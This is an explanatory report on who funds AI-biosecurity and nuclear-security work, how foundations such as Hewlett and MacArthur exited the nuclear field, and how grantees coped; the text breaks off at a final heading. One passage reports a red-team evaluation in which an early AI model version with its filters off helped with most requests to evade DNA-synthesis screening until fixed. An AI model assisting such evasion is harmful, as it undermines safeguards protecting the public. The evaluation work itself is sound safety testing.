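# When major funders leave biosecurity and nuclear security, and what can replace them

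## Who pays for work on AI and biological risk

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and to limit the harm from outbreaks that do occur. A growing part of this work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). AI-biosecurity organizations are nonprofits and research groups that try to reduce biological risks that AI may increase, or that use AI to defend against biological risks. They depend on a few large donors. The most important is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

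Biological risk is a concern because synthesizing a pathogen now costs less than $100,000 and AI models outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, as Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point out in *Biosecurity Strategy*. They add that defense improves more slowly than offense because much of it is physical equipment that somebody has to build and install.

### What the organizations do

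Biological-risk evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the nonprofit SecureBio, describes a recent one. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The finding with the most practical effect was that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

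It is hard to say how much danger a score of 61% implies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The effect was weaker in physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. AI did not substantially raise the number who completed the procedures, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of five tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on this gap between test scores and real risk. Closing the gap requires repeating expensive trials. Even the cheap tests need repeating, because the same model can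 respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now reruns its set of 542 biology prompts regularly for this reason, according to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Evaluators therefore need to keep their staff between model releases if they are to test each new model.

Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence, or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening means that the supplier checks the order for dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It began as a voluntary practice, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces its path into US executive action and proposed laws. On November 5, 2026, the US government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy from approved suppliers that screen, with the rules taking effect in stages over 340 days. Specialists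 welcomed the policy but said it leaves out researchers without federal money, has no force outside the United States, and does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, according to reporting by the journal *Science* collected in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Congress could extend the rules to everyone else, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

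Nonprofits and their donors do the remaining work. Some argue for laws, and others look for weaknesses in screening systems. The private funder Sentinel Bio has also set targets for the industry. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic trials.

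Early detection means noticing an outbreak while few people have caught it. Most surveillance relies on recognizable symptoms or on tests for known molecular features. *Request for Proposals*, a call for new detection methods from the US nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, points out that a new or engineered pathogen may show neither. The main alternative is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one organism. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, proposes in his essay *The four pillars* that the world should recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so detection has to come when roughly 0.1% of people have been infected. He estimates that a first version would cost under about $100 million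 a year. Funding would have to continue because the network can detect outbreaks only while it keeps sampling.

Protective equipment and clean air work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie favors the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask with replaceable filters that typically costs less than $50 and keeps out 99% of particles. If the infected person and the healthy person both wear one, the reductions multiply, and one particle in 10,000 gets through. He estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million. That is under $17 a mask, and he puts the current price at $20 to $80, so the estimate holds only if the price falls. Options for cleaning indoor air include filters, disinfectant vapors and far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne microbes in occupied rooms. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving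 lists groups it has supported, including ProEquip, which works on mask stockpiles for workers in critical infrastructure, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops the masks, lights and vapors.

Policy work ranges from drafting screening laws to persuading a health ministry to buy masks, and sometimes it involves warning about a new danger. For example, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund worked with more than 30 scientists on the danger of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They published their case in *Science* with a 300-page technical report. Official bodies can be very small. Scharfman and Strahle note that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has four staff and $2.2 million a year.

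### Why private donors pay

Hardly anyone buys protection against AI and biological risks, because the buyer bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others. An outbreak detector protects millions of people who paid nothing for it, and a safer AI model mostly benefits people outside the company that paid to make it safer. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that this is true of AI and biotechnology in general, since the rewards of advancing the technology come quickly and go to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. Coefficient Giving has an interest in saying so because it wants more donors to fund such work, but the reasoning is standard economics. The exceptions are partial. For instance, AI developers want evaluations of their models, but outsiders trust a test less if the developer has paid for it.

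Economists usually assign such problems to government, but much of what governments spend under the name of biosecurity goes to diseases they already know. In October 2026 the British government backed a £54 million research program that includes new livestock vaccines and measures against antibiotic resistance on farms (FarmingUK, *UK backs £54m biosecurity research drive to tackle livestock diseases*, 2026). This spending is sensible, but Snyder-Beattie argues that preparing for a list of threats fails against an adversary who can choose one that is not on it. Later that month Britain put money into AI and biology through its own laboratory. Government funding and company commitments to the laboratory total up to £300 million (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that £100 million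 of this is public money and that the rest, from OpenAI and Anthropic, consists of credits and access to models rather than cash.

Governments can also assign a task without paying for it. According to 王, the new US screening policy gives much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, without money to match. Governments do sometimes pay. US departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, but Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would need protection to keep essential services running.

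### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes, investigate possible grants and recommend them to Good Ventures, which provides the money. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and Tuna intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so they plan for this funding to end, though possibly not for decades.

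Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, and in November 2025 it turned its programs into funds that several donors can join. Its chief executive reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), and more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

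Those averages probably make biosecurity's position look better than it is. By late 2025 outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, and most of it went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. Coefficient Giving cannot simply move such money to biosecurity if Good Ventures leaves a gap there, because each donor has chosen particular causes. Berger wrote that their dollars "are not fungible", meaning that one donor's money cannot replace another's.

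Funding is growing quickly for now. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants totaled $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by early September, according to its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In the spring, it had expected to direct more than $100 million over the whole year. These totals cover all its biosecurity work, including masks and mirror bacteria, and only part of that work directly concerns AI. They may also overstate the rise in what organizations can spend each year, because funders often count a three-year grant in full in the year they approve it.

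Good Ventures shows no sign of leaving biosecurity. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it said it expected to continue all the work that Good Ventures had been funding. Reid wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (November 30, 2026) that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving overall, though the $3.5 billion is for global health. But in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding parts of several fields while it was still rich and its founders were still committed to giving.

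### Kinds of grant

A funder's departure affects an organization differently depending a good deal on the kind of grant it holds. The recipient may spend general support on anything within its mission, while a restricted grant pays only for a named project. Many organizations have both. The list of grants that Open Philanthropy published under its old name includes $4 million in general support for SecureBio and $3.43 million for SecureBio's detection project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Policy groups also received grants, including about $5.1 million in general support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A much smaller and narrower grant provided $43,484 for a single retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention.

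Suppose an organization spends $400,000 a month and has $4.8 million in the bank. Its runway, the number of months it can operate without new income, appears to be twelve. But suppose $3.6 million is restricted to a sequencing project that costs $100,000 a month. The project is funded for three years, but only $1.2 million is left for everything else, including the director, the accountant and the team that tests AI models. Those expenses total $300,000 a month, so the money lasts four months. After four months, the project would still have money but no organization to run it. If the full $4.8 million were general support, the managers could decide what to keep and would have a year to look for other donors.

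Grant length also matters because a funder can end its support after a one-year grant simply by not renewing, and the recipient may learn of this with only months of money left. A multi-year grant gives more warning, if the funder honors it, and lets an organization hire people who would not move for a one-year job. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program offers everything from small project grants to multi-year grants for organizations. Some of its recent AI safety grants are also long and large, including a recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Such a grant protects its holder for longer, but it also pays for a bigger staff, so the organization will need more replacement funding when it ends.

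Coefficient Giving is preparing for new donors to enter these fields, but has written that nobody knows how much money will come or when. If Good Ventures stopped paying for this work, what would be lost, how fast, and who could pay instead?

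## What counts as a funder exit, and why foundations leave

A funder exit is a lasting end to a funder's grants in a field or part of a field, whether the funder planned it or ran out of money. Philanthropy has no agreed definition. Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues point out in *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* that writers use the word for anything from ending one funding relationship to leaving a whole country. Some funders count only intentional withdrawals, as Jaime Vazquez of the Pew Charitable Trusts did in a 2026 interview with Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders. This definition excludes a donor's bankruptcy, which can hurt recipients more than a planned withdrawal.

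Several more ordinary events can look like exits to the organization losing the money. A foundation that declines to renew one grant may give the same amount to another group in the field, so the field loses nothing. A budget cut hurts more organizations, but the foundation keeps the staff who know the subject, and it can raise the budget again. A foundation can also change strategy while staying in the field. One of the ocean funders interviewed by Le Cornu and colleagues moved from designing marine protected areas to putting them into practice, and some grantees dropped out while new ones came in.

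A foundation can also close after spending all its assets. After its board decided to do this, the Winston Foundation, which supported nuclear disarmament, phased out its work over seven years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years*. Such plans are becoming more common. In the introduction to *Exit Strategies* (2017), a special issue of the journal The Foundation Review, Behrens cites an estimate that 19% of family foundations created between 2010 and 2014 plan to spend everything, compared with 3% of those created before 1970. Grantees still lose their funder, as they would in an exit, but they have often known the date for years and have received money that a permanent foundation would have kept invested.

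Exits themselves differ in four ways that matter to recipients:

- **Notice.** This determines whether an organization can look for new donors before its reserves run out.
- **Share of the field's money.** If the departing funder supplied a share *s*, the others must raise their giving by *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss. That is about 5% if the funder supplied a twentieth of the money and 50% if it supplied a third. If it supplied 80%, the others would have to give five times as much as before.
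- **Surviving assets.** A foundation that still has its endowment can pay for a gradual departure. A bankrupt one cannot.
- **Reversibility.** A rich foundation could in principle return, but this gets harder once its specialists have left.

### Two exits from nuclear security

Nuclear security offers better-documented precedents than biosecurity, although the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also once had a biosecurity program and ended it.

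The W. Alton Jones Foundation, built on an oil executive's fortune, took up nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Leading the Charge*, a takeover of the oil company had greatly increased the value of its shares, and the founder's family chose nuclear arms and the environment as the foundation's two causes. In September 2001 the foundation announced without warning that it was dissolving, and its employees found out the same day. Six months later, *Lost foundation*, an article in the local newspaper The Hook, reported that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, had lost its third-largest funder. The family gave no reason for the closure. Former employees guessed that the founder's grandchildren wanted to fund different things, or that the family thought the staff had too much control.

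The $400 million endowment went to three new foundations run by the founder's descendants. US foundations must pay out about 5% a year, so roughly $20 million a year would still go to charity. The head of an association of small foundations told The Hook that the country had 59,000 foundations and no shortage of funds for good causes. That was little comfort to groups working on nuclear weapons. One of the three successors reportedly planned to concentrate on housing for the rural poor, and the original foundation's nuclear expert, George Perkovich, had already moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The original foundation promised to honor its existing commitments, which helped organizations whose grants had not yet ended.

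The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation left the same field much more carefully. Its Nuclear Security Initiative made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, or about $3.5 million a year, according to the final evaluation, ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put all private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. The periods differ, but on these figures other funders could have replaced Hewlett by giving about 8% more. The gap was larger in Brazil and Turkey, where Hewlett was the main funder of efforts to build up nuclear expertise. The evaluators could not say who would continue that work.

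Hewlett had always meant the initiative to be temporary but set no end date, and when it extended the grants, people began to hope that it would stay. In 2013 it decided to end the initiative. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) attributes the decision to changing priorities at the foundation and shrinking opportunities in nuclear policy. Hewlett told grantees a full year before their final grants. It gave some of its main grantees more general support than usual, paid for consultants to help with organizational weaknesses, and encouraged other funders to stay. Those funders still found the exit "abrupt and opaque". Hewlett had worked closely with them for years but made the decision without them. Grantees had to put more effort into fundraising just when the negotiations with Iran were creating a lot of work.

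Two of the four people who wrote that article worked at Hewlett, so its criticism of the foundation is fairly credible. But ORS Impact finished its evaluation in March 2015, soon after the last grants. ORS Impact could record how people felt about the exit, but it was too early to find out which organizations and projects would survive.

### Why foundations leave

Sometimes a foundation concludes that its strategy will not reach its goal, which depends a lot on how ambitious the goal was. Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets, including agreements between the United States and Russia and treaties that needed Senate consent. ORS Impact thought this was too much for the time and money available. A foundation that sets such targets will probably miss most of them even if its grants are useful. Hewlett's grantees, for example, helped win Senate approval of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting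 US and Russian nuclear weapons.

New leaders also bring new priorities. Julia Stasch inherited 18 programs when she became president of the MacArthur Foundation in 2014. By the time she left in 2019, the foundation was winding down 13 areas of work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Losing one supporter inside a foundation can also be enough to end a program. One person told Le Cornu and colleagues that a foundation dismantled a program after a trustee died. However, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017) describes a foundation whose new leaders wanted to end an initiative after five years, until an outside evaluation persuaded them to continue.

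Donors can tire of a subject, especially if the problem looks much the same every year. They may also worry about their reputation. A critic called the W. Alton Jones Foundation's promotion of a 1996 book on synthetic hormones "a major public embarrassment", though The Hook did not link this to the foundation's dissolution. Reputation mattered more in Good Ventures' partial withdrawal in 2024.

Foundations often leave a field because they would rather fund something else. The Hewlett Foundation still had money for security work when it left the nuclear field. In 2014, the year of its last nuclear grants, it began a ten-year cyber policy program that came to $163.6 million, according to its *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024). That is more than six times what it had spent on nuclear security.

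Finally, the fortune can shrink or disappear. One of the ocean funders recalled that its foundation laid off half its staff and cut many grantees after a financial bubble burst. The FTX Future Fund's collapse in 2022 was a more extreme case.

Good work gives an organization some protection when a foundation is asking whether its strategy is succeeding, but much less against a new president or a market crash. A critic of the Hewlett Foundation wrote in *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program*, a Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion piece about a different Hewlett program, that no grantee can count on renewal after a change of leadership, and that even successful ones hear that the foundation is moving in a different direction.

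### Why security work is especially exposed

Success in this field usually means that something terrible did not happen. Krepon, an arms control specialist whose own work MacArthur had supported, argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that every year without such an outcome takes considerable effort and counts as a success for the funders. But a quiet year is weak evidence that the grants worked. Suppose grants halve the annual chance of a nuclear war, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a war is then about 95% with the grants and 90% without them. After ten such years, both a foundation and its critics have learned almost nothing about whether its money helped.

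Funders therefore have to look at intermediate results, such as treaties and better-informed officials. These also take a long time. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people have been trying to end the production of material for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Grantees' reports don't help much. Hewlett's staff judged that more than 80% of grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubted how candid the reports were, since a grantee that admitted failure could lose its next grant.

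Each departure does more harm because there are so few funders. N Square's *After Eight* names the five large funders that set up N Square, a joint effort to find new approaches to nuclear risks: MacArthur, Hewlett, Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Skoll Foundation and Ploughshares Fund. Hewlett and MacArthur have since closed their nuclear programs.

Much of this applies to biosecurity. If a detection network has never caught a new pathogen, it is hard for donors to tell whether it ever will. Groups that test AI models are in a somewhat better position, because a developer may fix a problem within weeks and donors can see the fix.

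### Should they leave?

Most defenses of leaving start from a foundation's limited budget. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch at MacArthur, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation that never ends programs cannot change with the times or support a wider range of grantees. This is true, but it only shows that a foundation has to end some programs. To decide which, it would need to compare what its money does in the old field with what it could do in the new one. Other things equal, this comparison favors staying in a field with few other funders, because nobody else is likely to replace the money. Krepon also objected that MacArthur's assets had grown with the stock market, so it was less constrained than it seemed, and that homelessness, the problem it was turning to, would persist too.

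Another argument is that no field should depend on a single funder. A dominant funder can deter others, and one told Kibbe that its central role had made it harder to attract other donors. A dominant funder can also keep weak organizations going. Toma describes groups on "philanthropic life-support", whose only funder gives them enough to survive but too little to do their work well. On this view, an exit forces overdue mergers and closures and gives new funders a chance to reshape the field.

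But a funder's departure does not by itself bring in new funders. Toma, who saw an opportunity in MacArthur's exit, was also very confident that it would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Those who leave may include some of the best researchers, since they have the most offers elsewhere. In one exit that Kibbe studied, a foundation executive reported that only two of ten grantees had been able to continue the work as planned. The danger of depending on one funder is a much stronger reason for that funder to help find other donors while it is still paying than to leave before they have arrived. Some of the funders who met with Le Cornu and colleagues went further and questioned whether foundations need to exit at all.

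### Advice on leaving well

The guides to responsible exits largely agree that funders should plan for the end when they begin, tell grantees early and explain why, reduce grants gradually, and make the last ones flexible. Funders should also introduce grantees to other funders and coordinate with those funders so that several do not leave at once. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, add that earlier guides paid too little attention to the grantees' side. Bell's employer, the Skillman Foundation in Detroit, reduced its grants over three years and gave more to the organizations that would be hit hardest. It also provided separate money for planning and fundraising, because nonprofits tend to spend everything on their immediate work.

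Kibbe's 19 interviews suggest that funders should not rely on a last grant for fundraising help. One foundation paid for fundraising consultants for organizations it had largely created, and none of the consulting seems to have worked. Another funder did better by bringing in new donors itself. Nearly all the interviewees recommended planning the exit from the start, but almost none of the funders had done so.

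The evidence behind this advice is thin. GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013), a practical guide, says there is no solid basis for defining good practice. Le Cornu and colleagues list 52 recommended practices, but these come from what funders did or advised, and nobody checked whether grantees did better as a result. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Foundation Exits* (2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked both funders and grantees how funding relationships end. Only about 43 of the 407 foundations and nonprofits invited (10.6%) took part, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

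A better study would follow similar organizations for several years after their funders left and compare those that had one year's notice with those that had three. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health that the field rarely goes back to measure medium- and long-term effects. Until somebody does, the case for long notice and flexible final grants rests mostly on common sense, which is probably right here because both give managers more time and more choices. Both also require a funder that still has money, so if a funder collapses suddenly, only the preparation an organization has already done for itself will help.

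## MacArthur, 2021–2024: an announced departure from nuclear security

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees about three years' warning and spent roughly $30 million during its exit. Even so, most of the organizations it tried hardest to protect were still worried about money in 2024, and much of the replacement funding that people expected in 2022 had never arrived. The exit is unusually well documented because the foundation hired the same outside firm to assess the program before the decision and again at the end.

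### From general support to a "Big Bet"

MacArthur set up a program on international peace and security in 1984. According to the foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation was tiny when MacArthur began supporting it, and Harvard's Belfer Center received some of its first money from MacArthur in 1984. After the Cold War, grantees contributed to creating the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons and materials. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades.

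In 2015 the foundation reorganized this work as a "Big Bet", its name for a time-limited program aimed at transformative change. The goal was to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate the world's stockpiles. The milestones were stronger and more stable treaties and norms restraining nuclear weapons by 2025, and a negotiated agreement between countries on the materials by 2030.

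MacArthur kept giving general support to groups such as the Arms Control Association that worked on many other nuclear issues. But its nuclear grantmaking now had an end date and a single, very ambitious goal.

### What the assessment judged

ORS Impact, which had evaluated Hewlett's nuclear program, carried out the assessment. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) examined 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations, using evidence from May 2019 to June 2020. It assessed whether there was a "line of sight" to the goals, meaning a clear likelihood that the work so far would lead to them.

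They checked the plan one step at a time and found that the first step had worked. Grantees had given officials credible proposals and kept unofficial talks going between hostile governments. Grantees had also contributed to a few national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and US funding for research on submarine fuel that could not be used in weapons.

But the evaluators found no sign that this work was making the wider system of treaties stable enough for the later goals. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from two arms control treaties, and the system was "considerably weaker" than in 2015. Talks on a treaty to stop producing the materials had stalled, and it wasn't clear that grantees could do anything about the causes.

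Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was no clear way to reach the 2025 goal unless conditions improved and the foundation changed its strategy. They also listed opportunities for further work, such as managing the risks of new reactor designs. They judged one strategy against its own deadlines, and the MacArthur Foundation warned that the evaluation did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly was "a misuse of this report".

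In February 2021 MacArthur published the findings. In the same month it emailed grantees that it was ending the whole program.

### Two accounts of the decision

In a reflection on 2021, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program, wrote that the foundation was leaving because, after a long review, it did not see a way to reach its goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. Chang added, in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, that every Big Bet was time-limited and had a midpoint review.

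This explains why the strategy ended, but not why MacArthur didn't replace it with a better one. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called this "puzzling", since the foundation could have moved the money to nuclear work with a better chance of success.

Joan Rohlfing, the president of NTI, has attributed the decision to changes within the foundation. Palfrey had recently become president and was reviewing its priorities, and its leaders and board knew less about nuclear issues than they had during the Cold War. At about the same time, the head of the nuclear program left for another foundation. By mid-2020, in Rohlfing's account, nobody was left inside MacArthur to argue for the work. She also said that the foundation never explained why it had dropped the field instead of revising the strategy.

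Neither account is neutral. NTI had received MacArthur money, and Rohlfing was not in the boardroom. But Emma Belcher, who had led the program, did leave in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. MacArthur's treatment of climate change also suggests that it could end a Big Bet without leaving the field. In 2024 Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy he was confident the foundation would still fund climate work after that Big Bet closed in 2026.

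Both accounts could be true. The assessment gave the board a reason to stop, and perhaps no one had enough standing to propose an alternative. If so, grantees could have done little to change the decision, because their results were not the main issue.

### How MacArthur spent its last $30 million

MacArthur called its wind-down grants the "capstone". The MacArthur Foundation counts 52 of them. It made the last ones in 2022, and the projects were due to finish in 2024. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), also the work of ORS Impact, sorts most of the money into four parts:

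| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Give flexible support to "anchor" organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

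Only the funding in the last row was mainly meant to help existing organizations survive, and it made up about 43% of the $30 million. The Big Bet had funded 88 organizations, so most were not among the ten. Much of the remaining money paid for new work in a field that was about to have less funding.

The foundation believed that a more diverse field would do better in future policy debates and in fundraising. That may be right in the long run, but newcomers also needed jobs after the grants ended. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The deterrence researchers had only about two years, which the evaluators considered too short for much rigorous research.

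Some grantees used the flexibility well. One persuaded an individual donor to match its general support. Another proposed to put its final award into a permanent endowment for a nuclear policy fellowship.

Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was grateful to have three years to prepare for MacArthur's exit. The Bulletin had lost another large funder when the W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved in 2001, but this time it received a wind-down grant. Even so, Bronson told Inside Philanthropy in early 2024 that the exit "is proving disruptive".

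The effect depended a lot on how much of an organization's budget MacArthur had supplied. The Arms Control Association was getting $400,000 a year in general support, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters in July 2021 "with considerable urgency". By 2024 he was describing the center as very stable. Fundraisers naturally stress the danger, so his later statement is probably a better guide to how the center fared.

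### How big was the gap?

Toma made the most careful early estimate of the funding gap in 2022, when she was executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group. Between 2014 and 2020, MacArthur supplied about $15 million of the roughly $47 million a year that private donors gave to nuclear issues. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced a new nuclear program and expected to give around $10 million a year. MacArthur's wind-down grants would last until 2023. After that, Toma reasoned, annual funding would fall by about $5 million, to about $42 million.

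Toma warned that these numbers were misleading on their own, since some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders. A new donor could restore the field's total funding without supporting any of those grantees. She also listed several uncertainties, including whether Longview's funding would grow, though a larger danger was that very little of it would materialize at all.

MacArthur's share of nuclear funding is uncertain. Toma's figures imply 32%. Rohlfing cited MacArthur's own estimate of around 45%. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, an opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy from the autumn of 2022, put it at nearly 60% of the previous year's funding. To make up for the loss, the other funders would have had to raise their giving by 47%, 82% or 150% respectively.

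Part of the disagreement probably arises because a database counts multi-year grants in full in the first year. MacArthur committed a large part of its $30 million around 2021, which would have raised its share for that year.

The $42 million forecast looks optimistic compared with yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, the database behind Toma's figures. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. The 2021 total was already well below Toma's forecast, while MacArthur was still making grants. Funding had fallen by $56.5 million since 2018, almost four times MacArthur's average annual giving, so its exit cannot fully explain the drop.

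These totals also have limitations. Late reporting can make the most recent year look low. The totals are hard to reconcile with Toma's average, which would imply only about $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015, unless the database changed in the meantime. They also end before MacArthur's exit took full effect. Specialists' rough estimates from 2023 put the remaining funding at $30 million to $40 million a year, which is below Toma's forecast but not far enough below to suggest that the field had collapsed.

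### What the anchor organizations had found by 2024

For the final evaluation, ORS Impact held 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half the interviews were with grantees and the rest with outside experts and funders. All ten anchor organizations had tried to raise money, and "nearly half" had secured some replacement funding. Most of the ten, with or without replacement funding, worried about whether they could keep working as before. A couple thought that their organization or the field was in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident.

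"Nearly half" of ten presumably means four. The evaluation's summary counts "some form or amount" of replacement funding, which could include almost any grant. Suppose an organization that had received $400,000 a year from MacArthur found a one-year grant of $50,000 for a conference. It would count as a success, although the grant replaced an eighth of the money for one year and could not be spent on rent. An organization that replaced the full amount with five years of general support would count the same.

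The measure also doesn't account for where the money came from. If one anchor organization won a grant that would otherwise have gone to another nuclear group, the field's total funding did not increase. The interviews ended in July 2024, when some wind-down grants may still have been paying salaries. A rating of "good progress" seems generous on this evidence.

MacArthur's staff later endorsed the usual advice to plan a program's end when it begins. The nuclear security program had been time-limited since 2015 but closed earlier than planned, and Tierney said nobody he knew in the field had expected MacArthur to leave.

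### The replacements

Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York, and was ready to begin. But it was relying on the FTX Future Fund for roughly $10 million a year, and the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, another possible funder, raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview was left with about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023. With that figure in place of the $10 million, Toma's calculation gives a gap of $14.5 million instead of $5 million, and a total of $32.5 million for the field.

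The next substantial attempt came in April 2025, more than four years after MacArthur's notice. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a joint effort with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, and planned to distribute it over two years. At up to $5.1 million a year, the consortium is about a third the size of MacArthur's old program.

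The amount of new money is smaller still. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects in January 2026. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists eight of those projects, and about $3 million of the money, among Carnegie's own grants, so the other members contributed around $2.5 million. Carnegie has funded nuclear work since the 1980s, so its share adds to the field's funding only if it did not cut other nuclear grants to pay for it.

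All 12 awards are for specific projects, such as a model of nuclear escalation in orbit and an estimate of China's nuclear program, so they do not replace the general support MacArthur had given many groups. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but nine of the 12 are smaller. About one in 40 of the nearly 500 applications succeeded.

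Federal cuts had also made competition for foundation funding harder. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) welcomed the consortium but noted that the Trump administration was withdrawing grants from outside researchers, some of whom would presumably turn to the same few foundations.

### The field and the foundation in 2026

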